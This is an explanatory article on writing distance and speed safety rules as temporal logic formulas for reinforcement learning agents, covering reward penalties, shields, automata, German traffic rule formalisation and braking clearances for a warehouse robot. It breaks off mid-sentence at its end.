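# Safety rules on distance and speed as temporal logic formulas in reinforcement learning

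## What does it mean to give a learning agent a safety rule as a formula?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. The agent may control a robot, drone or car, for example. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how something changes over time, such as "the robot always stays half a metre from the pillar" or "the robot eventually reaches the shelf". Computer scientists first used these languages to prove facts about programs, and since the mid-2010s researchers have also used them to state what a learning agent must and must not do. A safety rule written this way has an exact meaning, so given a complete record of a robot's positions and speeds on one trip, a computer can work out whether the robot followed the rule.

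### Learning by trial and error

The agent acts in small time steps. At each step it observes the state, meaning the quantities that describe it and its surroundings at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using its policy, usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an action. One full run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through.

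The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that matters for what comes next. For a moving robot, position alone is not enough, because a robot one metre from a pillar may be parked there or heading straight for it.

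The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards with later ones scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, points that arrive five seconds from now count about 60% as much as points that arrive now. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent can only maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the possible outcomes of its choices. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

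This procedure gives a new agent no information about what a pillar is. The agent's first actions are close to random, and it learns to avoid the pillar by driving into it and losing points. It usually has to crash more than once, because the network has to learn the lesson for many angles and speeds. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary agent as exploring at random and carrying out undesired actions several times on its way to a good policy. Some exploration also has to continue after the agent has become fairly competent, since an agent that only repeats what has worked cannot discover anything better.

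### A robot, a pillar and a slow zone

For example, a wheeled robot might carry boxes across a warehouse floor that has a pillar and a slow zone.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Braking | 2 m/s² |
| Acceleration | up to 1 m/s² |
| Time between decisions | 0.1 s |
| Distance to keep from the pillar | at least 0.5 m |
| Speed in the slow zone | at most 0.5 m/s |

Between two decisions the robot can thus gain at most 0.1 m/s or shed 0.2 m/s.

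The first rule in words is "stay at least half a metre from the pillar", and the second is "drive at most half a metre per second in the slow zone". Write d for the distance to the pillar in metres and v for the speed in metres per second. Each rule then rests on a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a single state:

- distance: d ≥ 0.5
- speed: the robot is outside the slow zone, or v ≤ 0.5

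A robot at d = 0.8 and v = 1.2 outside the zone satisfies both the distance and speed predicates. If the same robot is inside the zone, the speed predicate is false. Each predicate applies to a single moment, so a temporal operator, here "always", is needed to extend it to a whole trajectory.

Both rules are invariances, the simplest kind of safety requirement, in which one predicate must hold in every state. Temporal logic can also express requirements that can't be checked by looking at a single state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, whenever it opens, must stay open for at least three seconds.

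### Why a collision penalty is not a rule

The obvious way to keep the robot off the pillar is to take points away when it comes too close. Suppose the robot can either drive around the pillar or squeeze through a gap beside it. The gap saves time worth 10 points. In 5% of attempts a wheel slips, the robot ends up closer than half a metre, and it loses 100 points. Compared with the detour, the gap is worth on average

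10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points.

That is greater than zero, so the best policy takes the gap every time and breaks the distance rule on about 50 of every 1,000 trips. The agent has correctly learned to maximize its reward function, and further training would only make it take the gap more consistently.

Raising the penalty to 300 changes the sum to 10 − 15 = −5, and the robot takes the detour. But it will still take any other shortcut worth 10 points if the risk of a violation is below 10/300, or about 3.3%. With a penalty of P points, this threshold is 10/P, which shrinks as P grows but never reaches zero. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore risk a violation whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

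How well do designers set this price in practice? Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked it out for published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that reaches its destination, a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and solved for the probability of success p at which driving and parking come out equal:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

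For the warehouse gap, with the detour replacing the parked car, the three returns are 0, 10 and −90. This gives p = 0.9, so the reward function allows any risk up to 10%. Nine of the published functions could be tested this way, and seven of them gave a higher return to the crash than to the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have allowed a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. These are research papers from 2021 and earlier, and nobody proposed to put the cars on the road. Still, the result is hard to attribute to a few careless teams. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned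 something satisfactory, and a weight chosen that way need not reflect anyone's view of acceptable risk.

Knox and colleagues point out that an enormous crash penalty can stop an agent from learning. An untrained agent that crashes on most trips may correctly learn that it should not move at all, and then it stops improving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty in steps as the agent improves. Other parts of the reward also affect safety. In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a heavier collision penalty made the driving policy more cautious, while a larger penalty per action made it faster and riskier. So a designer who only wants quicker deliveries can make the robot less safe without changing the safety term.

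A bare penalty also gives the agent little information. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that reward functions that only punish collisions score a near miss the same as a safe drive. Similarly, the warehouse robot would receive no penalty at either 0.51 m or 2 m.

A penalty and a rule can lead to the same policy. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* that if some policy satisfies a temporal logic formula with probability one, any method that maximises the expected return will find such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The detour around the pillar carries no risk, so for this one gap any penalty above 200 is large enough. But the 200 comes from dividing 10 by the 5% risk, and a designer seldom knows the risk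 before the robot has driven. The theorem also applies only to the final policy, so the robot may still hit the pillar while it is learning.

### Scoring, restricting and checking

A formula can enter the work at different points, and much depends on which.

The designer can use the formula to score how well a run satisfies the rule, and give the agent that score as a reward. This can fix the near-miss problem, since a run that never comes closer than 0.7 m can score higher than one that passes at 0.51 m. The trade-off between safety and other rewards remains, because the agent still adds the score to those rewards and maximises the total.

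The formula can restrict the agent's actions. A separate component between the agent and the motors allows only actions after which the robot can still keep the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues call this component a shield and compute it in advance from the formula and a coarse model of the environment. The shield has to look ahead. In their example, a car driving towards a cliff must slow down long before anything has gone wrong. Because the shield enforces the rule, the reward doesn't need to cover safety. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, describe a car whose reward encourages a fast trip while a formula sets the speed limit and the following distance. In the warehouse, if the model includes the slipping wheel, the shield keeps the robot out of the gap however much reward the saved time would earn.

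A designer can also use the formula to check a finished policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines this task as proving that the policy's trajectories satisfy the formula from every initial state in some set. A weaker check, falsification, searches for a trajectory that breaks the formula. This search can turn up useful counterexamples, but finding none doesn't prove that the policy satisfies the formula. Neither check makes the policy safer by itself, and if the policy fails, the designer has to change it or train again.

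The literature often divides these roles more finely. For instance, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists temporal logic as a task language, a source of reward, a shaping signal (extra reward that guides the learner) and an external controller. For safety, the important distinction is whether the agent can break the rule and take a penalty or is prevented from breaking it.

### How strong a guarantee, and from when

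Krasowski and colleagues sort methods for safe reinforcement learning by the kind of safety guarantee they give. With a soft guarantee, the designer encourages safety through the reward or a similar objective, but the agent can still try any action. The robot will usually keep its distance, but nobody can say in advance how often. A probabilistic guarantee sets a minimum frequency, for example that the robot keeps the rule on at least 99% of trips. With a hard guarantee, the robot keeps the rule on every run that the model of the robot and its surroundings allows.

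A hard guarantee holds only while the robot behaves as its model allows. If the model assumes the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and a wet floor cuts that to 1 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a conservative model that includes everything the real system might do that bears on safety. Without such a model, hard guarantees are not possible. Soft methods need no model, since the agent learns about danger from experience, and Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for them where an unsafe action does no major damage. They are less hopeful about relying on reward for safety elsewhere. Even with a correct reward function, an agent may behave unsafely in situations unlike those it trained on, or it may learn to act safely and neglect its task.

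Safety guarantees also differ in when they begin to apply. Yüksel and colleagues distinguish methods that arrive at a safe policy by the end of learning from methods that enforce safety throughout. With the first kind, a robot may hit the pillar several hundred times before it learns a safe policy. These collisions only use some computing time in a simulator, but on a real floor they could damage robots or injure people. Alshiekh and colleagues build the stricter requirement into their definition of safe reinforcement learning, under which the agent must satisfy the formula during both learning and execution.

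An agent that is kept safe during training does not automatically learn a safe policy. The 2019 driving experiments included an agent that could choose only safe actions. Such an agent never receives the collision penalty, so if engineers remove the restriction after training, the policy may not have learned to avoid the actions it blocked.

### From program proofs to robots

Philosophers developed temporal logic in the late 1950s to reason about time in natural language, as Harel and Vardi recount in their memorial tribute to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Pnueli brought it to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), where he reduced the correctness of programs to two main ideas. Invariance means that a property holds in every state of every possible execution, and eventuality means that one situation is guaranteed to follow another at some point. His examples were programs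 meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems, though he noted that the framework also applied to programs that drive robots. He left aside whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

Quantities such as distance and speed matter a great deal for physical machines. In 2004, Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic, which adds real-valued measurements and time windows to temporal logic. According to Manganaris and colleagues, roboticists were deriving controllers from temporal logic specifications by the end of the 2000s, at first for systems without learned components. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues extended this work to reinforcement learning by turning a formula into a reward. Aksaray and colleagues in 2016 and Li and colleagues in 2017 did the same with signal temporal logic. Also in 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues used formulas to block a learning agent's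 unsafe actions.

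## How are distance bounds and speed limits written in temporal logic?

Several temporal logics are in use for safety rules. The main differences between them are whether they include clock time, measured quantities and probabilities.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a trajectory as a sequence of steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, every label on a fixed list is either true or false. "inZone" could be one label and "d ≥ 0.5" another. How a program works out the labels from the sensors is outside the logic. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas, the operators have these meanings:

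| Formula | True at step t if |
|---|---|
| ¬φ (not) | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | both are true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | at least one is true at t |
| φ → ψ (if φ, then ψ) | φ is false at t, or ψ is true at t |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at t + 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at t or some later step |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at t and every later step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until just before that one |

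A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Some operators are shorthand for others. F φ means "true U φ", and G φ means ¬F¬φ, because "always far enough away" is the same as "never too close".

The distance rule for the warehouse robot becomes

G(d ≥ 0.5)

or, read aloud, "always, the distance to the pillar is at least half a metre". The speed rule becomes

G(inZone → v ≤ 0.5)

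which reads "always, if the robot is in the slow zone, its speed is at most half a metre per second". Outside the zone the "if" part is false, so the implication is true at any speed. Suppose the robot crosses into the zone at 0.6 m/s and has slowed to 0.4 m/s one step later. It has braked as hard as it can, but the implication was false for one step, so the whole trajectory violates the formula.

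A rule over several obstacles joins the predicates with "and":

G(d₁ ≥ 0.5 ∧ d₂ ≥ 0.5 ∧ … ∧ dₙ ≥ 0.5)

This is equivalent to n separate "always" formulas, or to one formula about the nearest obstacle.

All three rules are invariances, so an engineer could get the same result without temporal logic by listing the forbidden states. This is true even of the speed rule, because its condition and its limit concern the same moment. Much current research uses only rules of this form. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) train teams of simulated agents to carry a shared load, navigate and control traffic, and every shared constraint they consider is an "always" over a conjunction of distance-like predicates. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) also notes that formalised traffic rules rely heavily on "always", although its own formulas, which describe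 dangerous situations on motorways, mainly use "eventually" and "until". Temporal logic becomes worth using when a rule involves a deadline, an order of events, or a condition on what happened earlier.

### Adding seconds and measurements

LTL measures time only in steps. If the robot decides every 0.1 s, a designer can express "slow within one second" by chaining ten "next" operators, but the same formula means "within half a second" on a robot that decides every 0.05 s. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, object that LTL cannot model a duration and therefore suits fewer traffic rules. They use metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches a time window to each operator. Their version also has operators that refer to the past, such as O ("once", at some earlier moment) and S ("since").

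MTL formulas still use true-or-false labels. In signal temporal logic (STL), which goes back to Maler and Nickovic's *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), a predicate compares a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, as d ≥ 0.5 does, and the comparison is part of the formula. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in LTL. The timed operators have these definitions:

- G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
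- F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t to t′.

Comparing a distance or speed with its limit inside the formula (STL) or beforehand (MTL) gives the same true-or-false verdict. The numerical values are needed to measure robustness, which is how much a trajectory satisfies the rule.

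Now suppose people also walk around the warehouse, and the robot must be below 0.3 m/s within one second after a person comes within 2 m. With dₚ for the distance to the nearest person, one way to write this is

G(dₚ ≤ 2 → F[0,1](v < 0.3))

or "always, if a person is within two metres, then at some moment in the next second the speed is below 0.3 m/s". The window is relative to the moment at which the person is near, so a new one-second window opens at every such moment.

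This formula requires only one slow moment per window. With its acceleration of 1 m/s² and braking of 2 m/s², the robot could dip below 0.3 m/s, speed up to almost 1 m/s beside the person and brake again just in time. A stricter version can borrow a pattern from Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. In their example, after a trigger switches on, a voltage-like signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. For the robot, this gives

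G(↑(dₚ ≤ 2) → F[0,1] G[0,3](v < 0.3))

where ↑ marks the moment at which a predicate becomes true. In words, within one second of a person coming near, the robot is slow and then stays slow for three seconds. Whether it has obeyed may not be clear until four seconds after the person arrives. Yüksel and colleagues call the amount of future needed for a verdict the horizon of the formula and count it in samples, so here it is 40 samples.

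An "until" rule can govern the robot's departure from its charging dock. With c for the distance to the dock,

(v ≤ 0.3) U (c ≥ 1)

reads "the speed is at most 0.3 m/s until the robot is at least one metre from the dock". A robot that never leaves the dock violates this formula, because "until" includes the promise that the second part will come true. If staying put should be acceptable, the designer can use the weak until, W, which is also satisfied when the first part remains true forever.

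Definitions of "until" differ on whether the condition before "until" must hold at the first and last moments. Suppose the robot moves at 0.3 m/s and reaches 0.4 m/s in the same sample in which it first measures one metre to the dock. This trajectory passes under the LTL definition and that of Maler and Ničković, but fails under that of Yüksel and colleagues, which requires the condition to hold at the final moment too. Maler and Ničković also exempt the starting moment, which the other two definitions include. A single sample rarely matters physically, but it can make two checking programs give different results for the same recording.

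The end of a recording causes a similar problem. Standard LTL is defined over infinite sequences, but a robot's trip is finite. If a person comes near and the trip ends 0.4 s later with the robot still moving fast, the remaining 0.6 s of the window are missing. Maler and Ničković count the rule as broken in this case because they require the expected event to happen before the signal ends.

### Adding a probability

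A trajectory either satisfies an LTL or STL formula or it doesn't. To say that a policy keeps its distance 99% of the time, a designer needs a logic about the probabilities of trajectories. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common choice. It applies to a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and a Markov decision process becomes one as soon as the policy is fixed. The distance rule could then read

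P≥0.99 [G≤600 (d ≥ 0.5)]

or "with probability at least 0.99, the robot stays half a metre from the pillar for the next 600 steps", which is one minute at ten decisions a second.

PCTL has two layers. State formulas are true or false of a state, and they combine labels with "not", "and" and the probability operator P. Path formulas go inside the brackets of P and describe what happens from that state onward, using "next", "until", or "until" with a limit on the number of steps. "Always" is again a shorthand, so in basic operators the rule is P≤0.01 [true U≤600 (d < 0.5)], which requires the probability of coming too close within 600 steps to be at most 1%. A formula built with P is itself a state formula, so it can be part of a larger one. For example, dₚ ≤ 2 → P≥0.95 [F≤10 (v < 0.3)] allows the robot to miss the one-second deadline in up to 5% of cases.

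The meaning of a percentage limit on risk depends on the period it covers. If each minute carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of an hour without one is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A single recorded trip cannot satisfy or violate a PCTL formula, so checking one requires either the probabilities or enough trips to estimate them.

### What does "distance" measure?

The symbol d hides several decisions, and the designer has to make them before the formula has an exact meaning.

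The meaning of a distance bound depends on where the measurement starts and ends. Suppose the robot is a disc with a radius of 0.3 m and the pillar has a radius of 0.2 m. If d is the distance between their centres, they touch at d = 0.5, so the formula G(d ≥ 0.5) permits contact. A warehouse manager would expect the rule to keep a 0.5 m gap between the robot and the pillar, so d has to be the distance between their outlines, as in the running example. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020), which writes German motorway rules as formulas, measures from the front bumper of the following vehicle to the rear bumper of the one ahead. It measures along the lane, so on a bend the result is longer than the straight line between the bumpers.

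The designer also has to choose a norm, which combines offsets in different directions into one number. If the nearest point of the pillar is 0.4 m ahead and 0.4 m to the left, the Euclidean distance is about 0.57 m and the robot obeys the rule. Under the maximum norm, which takes the larger of the two offsets, the distance is 0.4 m and the robot breaks the rule. The forbidden area around a point is a circle under the Euclidean norm and a square under the maximum norm.

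Some designers avoid norms and compare coordinates directly. Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, use predicates such as x ≥ c to keep a robot arm away from obstacles on a table. They suggest, for example, keeping the arm out of a box around a person's arms while the person works there. Their formulas can join predicates with "and" but not with "or", so they can describe the inside of a box but not the outside, which means being to the left, or to the right, or in front, or behind. Their program therefore handles the box as a separate region to avoid. A time window such as G[10,40] works only if someone knows in advance that the person will be there from second 10 to second 40, whereas a condition such as personPresent → … does not require knowing the times in advance.

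Ordinary distance to an object is zero everywhere inside it, so slight and deep overlaps get the same value. Signed distance becomes more negative as the overlap deepens. Both give the same result when checking whether d ≥ 0.5 holds, so the sign matters only when an algorithm uses the size of the violation.

If the other object moves, the distance depends on both positions, so the state must include both. A recorded trajectory contains the other object's path, but during planning its future path is unknown. Yüksel and colleagues, whose agent has to reach moving targets, add the product of the target's top speed and the remaining time to the current distance. For an obstacle, the worst case is that it moves closer. If a forklift is 3 m away and travels at up to 1 m/s, it may be only 1 m away after two seconds, even if the robot stands still.

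A rule checked only at samples can miss violations between them. Maler and Ničković define STL over continuous time, so "always" covers every instant, whereas Zheng and colleagues evaluate their predicates only at the state after each decision. At 1.2 m/s the warehouse robot travels 0.12 m between decisions. It could be exactly 0.5 m from an obstacle at two consecutive samples and up to 0.06 m closer in between, since it needs half of the interval to approach and half to retreat. Requiring at least 0.56 m at each sample therefore keeps the distance from falling below 0.5 m between samples, for speeds up to 1.2 m/s. If the obstacle also moves, the extra margin depends on the relative speed. For two cars approaching each other at a relative speed of 30 m/s, with the same sampling interval, it is 1.5 m.

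The speed rule is similarly ambiguous, because a robot can be partly inside the zone. Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as being in every lane section it overlaps and apply the lowest speed limit of those sections. Under this convention, the robot is in the slow zone as soon as its front edge crosses the line.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements into safety and liveness. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules*, give the usual short version, in which safety means that something bad should never happen and liveness means that something good should eventually happen. The exact definitions turn on what a finite piece of trajectory can show:

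- A formula is a **safety** formula if every trajectory that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A formula is a **liveness** formula if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

G(d ≥ 0.5) is a safety formula because once the robot has been 0.49 m from the pillar, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the shelf" is a liveness formula because a robot that has driven for an hour without reaching the shelf might still get there. The dock rule with the ordinary "until" combines safety and liveness. Driving too fast too early violates it permanently, but waiting at the dock for any finite time does not.

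"Safety" has a somewhat different meaning here than in everyday usage. "Reach the shelf within 60 seconds" is a safety requirement because a robot that hasn't arrived by then has permanently failed it. The rule about slowing down near people is a safety requirement for the same reason. In general, adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement makes it a safety requirement. This is convenient for reinforcement learning, where training episodes are finite.

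A robot that never moves also satisfies both original warehouse rules if it starts in an allowed state. Making the robot useful requires a reward or another formula.

### From a formula to an automaton

A program can check a rule during a trip without storing the whole trajectory by translating the formula into an automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads one sample at a time and changes state according to a table. For a safety formula, one of these states means "violated", and the automaton never leaves it once it gets there.

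The automaton for G(d ≥ 0.5) has only two states, "fine" and "violated", and moves from the first to the second when it reads a distance below 0.5 m. It records only whether a violation has occurred, which again shows that the rule is just a set of forbidden states.

The timed rule, G(dₚ ≤ 2 → F[0,1](v < 0.3)), needs a counter. At ten samples a second, its automaton has a state "idle", ten states "waiting 1" to "waiting 10", and "violated":

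| Current state | Robot slow | Robot fast, person within 2 m | Robot fast, nobody within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | waiting 1 | idle |
| waiting k, with k from 1 to 9 | idle | waiting k + 1 | waiting k + 1 |
| waiting 10 | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Suppose the robot is driving at 1.2 m/s when a person steps out from behind a shelf. The automaton moves to "waiting 1". The robot brakes, and the next samples read 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 m/s, which takes the automaton to "waiting 5". The next sample reads 0.2 m/s, and the automaton returns to "idle", half a second after the person appeared. If the person walks away while the robot is still fast, the counter keeps running, because the formula has no exception for people who leave. A new window opens at every sample with a person nearby, but one counter is enough because the oldest window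 has the earliest deadline and one slow sample satisfies all the open windows.

The counter also gives the learning agent information it needs to follow the timed rule. Driving at 0.8 m/s with a person 1.5 m away is acceptable if the person has just arrived, but a violation if the robot has been driving like that for two seconds. The agent cannot distinguish these cases from position and speed alone, so position and speed do not form a Markov state. The designer can fix this by adding the automaton's state to the agent's observations. The timed rule then has the same form as the distance rule, "never enter the state 'violated'", so methods that can only avoid forbidden states can handle it too.

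Adding the automaton enlarges the state space. A longer deadline or a faster clock adds waiting states, and for complicated formulas the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Automata for liveness formulas contain states that the trajectory has to visit infinitely often. A "violated" state isn't enough for these formulas, because no finite beginning of a trajectory can refute them.

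### The German motorway rules

Traffic law contains many rules about distance and speed, which courts have interpreted for decades. Maierhofer and colleagues started from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise German-law terms that a lawyer could review, then defined the predicates, and finally wrote the formulas in metric temporal logic.

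The regulation requires a driver to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. The corresponding formula, slightly abridged, is

G(sameLane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cutInStarts) → gap > d_safe)

The safe-distance rule reads "always, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last three seconds, the gap to it exceeds the safe distance". A program evaluates the rule separately for each vehicle within sensor range. Without the cut-in exception, the rule would only define a set of forbidden states. The exception gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in, so the formula needs the backward-looking operator O to check whether a cut-in began within that time.

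Unlike the warehouse robot's half metre, the safe distance changes with speed:

d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t_react

The first term is the car's own braking distance from speed v at deceleration b. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which is subtracted because that vehicle also keeps moving while it brakes. The third is the distance the car covers before its brakes respond. Maierhofer and colleagues use b = 10 m/s², b_lead = 10.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s. If both vehicles drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 m. If the vehicle ahead drives at only 20 m/s, the safe distance is about 35 m.

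The speed rule applies a single temporal operator, "always", to four limits on the vehicle's speed v. The vehicle must obey the speed limit of its lane and the limit for its type (80 km/h for trucks). It must also be slow enough to stop within its field of view and to slow down for an upcoming limit without braking abruptly. Since all four limits must hold, the rule requires v to always be at or below the lowest of them.

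Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them from drone footage of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.92% kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limit, and 36.56% obeyed all the rules tested. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so the shares would presumably be lower over a whole journey. The distance threshold was also lenient because it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s, which suits a computer. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, the 11 m distance increases to 32 m. Perfect scores on some other rules carry little information. For example, no vehicle violated the rule about forming an emergency lane because the situation never came up in the recordings.

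The rule set also has one formula that forbids stopping on a motorway outside congestion and another that forbids driving so slowly as to hold up traffic. In the tests, holding up traffic meant driving 15 m/s or more below the permitted speed with no slow vehicle ahead. Both rules are "always" formulas over single states, so they are technically safety rules, although their purpose is to keep the car moving when it could stay safe by standing still.

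In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) similarly formalized traffic rules for German dual carriageways, using LTL without clock times. They split each rule into a premise that describes the situation, including any legal exceptions, and a conclusion that states what the car must do.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the motorway rules to intersections. Their stop-sign rule requires that whenever a car passes the stop line, it must already have stood still in front of the line for three seconds. A set of forbidden states is not enough to express this rule, because the car's position and speed at the line don't show whether it stopped earlier. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, which is low given that most of them never passed a stop sign. Many of those that did rolled through slowly or stopped on or just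 beyond the line.

More recent work combines the rules with language models. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules from English into metric temporal logic, and its prompt includes the maximum-speed rule as one of the worked examples. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving decisions and a separate calculation checks them. *SanDRA* expresses the safe-distance rule in a version of LTL for finite trajectories. This version has no time windows, so a duration such as the three seconds after a cut-in must be written as a number of steps.

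## How much distance does the agent need to be able to keep the rule?

Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.0 m from the pillar and driving straight towards it at 2 m/s. The distance rule, G(d ≥ 0.5), holds at this moment, but the robot can no longer keep it unless there is room to swerve. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), which is 1.0 m for b = 2 m/s². Even if the robot brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the half-metre line 0.29 s later at about 1.4 m/s and comes to rest touching the pillar.

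A program that only checks whether d ≥ 0.5 would not raise an alarm until the robot was already too close. To keep the rule, the agent has to stay farther away than the formula requires, and the distance it needs grows with its speed.

### Braking distance plus one decision

At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the pillar, the robot can still stop exactly on the half-metre line, provided it brakes immediately. It decides only every 0.1 s, though, and if it has just chosen to accelerate, it will keep accelerating until the next decision. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derive a clearance that covers this delay. They write A for the greatest acceleration, b for the braking deceleration and ε for the longest time between two decisions. In the worst case, two things happen in a row:

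1. The robot accelerates for the whole period ε. It travels εv + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε.
2. It then brakes to a standstill, which takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b).

The sum of the two distances, rearranged, is

clearance = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second covers the distance driven during the period and the extra braking distance due to the speed gained. Starting at 2 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 0.205 m in the first step and reaches 2.1 m/s, then needs 1.10 m to brake. It therefore needs a clearance of 1.31 m to avoid touching the pillar. The rule requires another half metre, for a total of 1.81 m.

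The formula assumes that the robot accelerates fully whenever it does not brake. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a less cautious version, which replaces A with the acceleration that the robot is about to choose. At 2 m/s this gives:

| Acceleration for the next 0.1 s | Distance needed from the pillar |
|---|---|
| +1 m/s² (full acceleration) | 1.81 m |
| 0 (constant speed) | 1.70 m |
| −1 m/s² (half braking) | 1.60 m |
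| −2 m/s² (full braking) | 1.50 m |

Below 1.50 m, the robot cannot keep the rule whatever it does. Between 1.50 m and 1.81 m, it can keep the rule with some actions but not with others. Methods that block an agent's unsafe actions, such as shields, need this information.

These clearances are larger than necessary in some directions, because Mitsch and colleagues measure them in the maximum norm to simplify the arithmetic in their proof. If the obstacle lies diagonally ahead, the robot may have to brake at a straight-line distance of up to 1.85 m when 1.31 m would be enough. The formula also requires more clearance than necessary on tight curves, where a robot can drive a long way without getting far from where it started.

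Still, the resulting speeds are practical indoors. Mitsch and colleagues calculate them for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s. It may drive at up to 1.48 m/s in a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, and at up to 0.61 m/s through a door that leaves 0.25 m of clearance.

### Obstacles that move

The robot needs more clearance if the obstacle is a forklift that can approach at up to V = 1 m/s instead of a pillar. It takes 0.1 s until the robot's next decision and then 1.05 s to brake from 2.1 m/s. In these 1.15 s, the forklift can come 1.15 m closer, so the required clearance rises from 1.31 m to 2.46 m, or 2.96 m with the half metre added. In general, the extra distance is V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

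This distance is enough for the robot to stop in time, but not to keep the original rule. Once the robot has stopped, the forklift can drive on and come within half a metre. Backing away might help for a while, but a robot in a corner has nowhere to go. Against an obstacle that may move however it likes, no starting distance in a closed warehouse guarantees G(d ≥ 0.5). The designer can assume that forklifts behave considerately, or weaken the rule to something the robot can achieve by itself:

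G(v > 0 → d ≥ 0.5)

In words, whenever the robot is moving, it is at least half a metre from the forklift. Roboticists call this kind of requirement passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues prove it for obstacles that may turn and change speed instantly but stay below the speed V. By the same formula, a stationary robot may set off again only when the forklift is more than 0.66 m away, since the robot needs time to pick up a little speed and brake again.

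A passively safe robot can still cause an accident. It may pull out in front of a forklift, brake, and come to rest just in time, but so close that the forklift cannot stop. The weakened formula holds throughout, because the robot was stationary at the moment of impact. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) discuss this problem in an earlier version of the article, and their answer in both versions is passive friendly safety. Here the robot must also leave the obstacle enough room to react and brake. The additional distance is

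V²/(2b_o) + τV

where b_o is the obstacle's braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. A forklift at 1 m/s whose driver reacts within one second and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 m. The following distances include the half metre, and the robot may accelerate fully if it has at least this much room:

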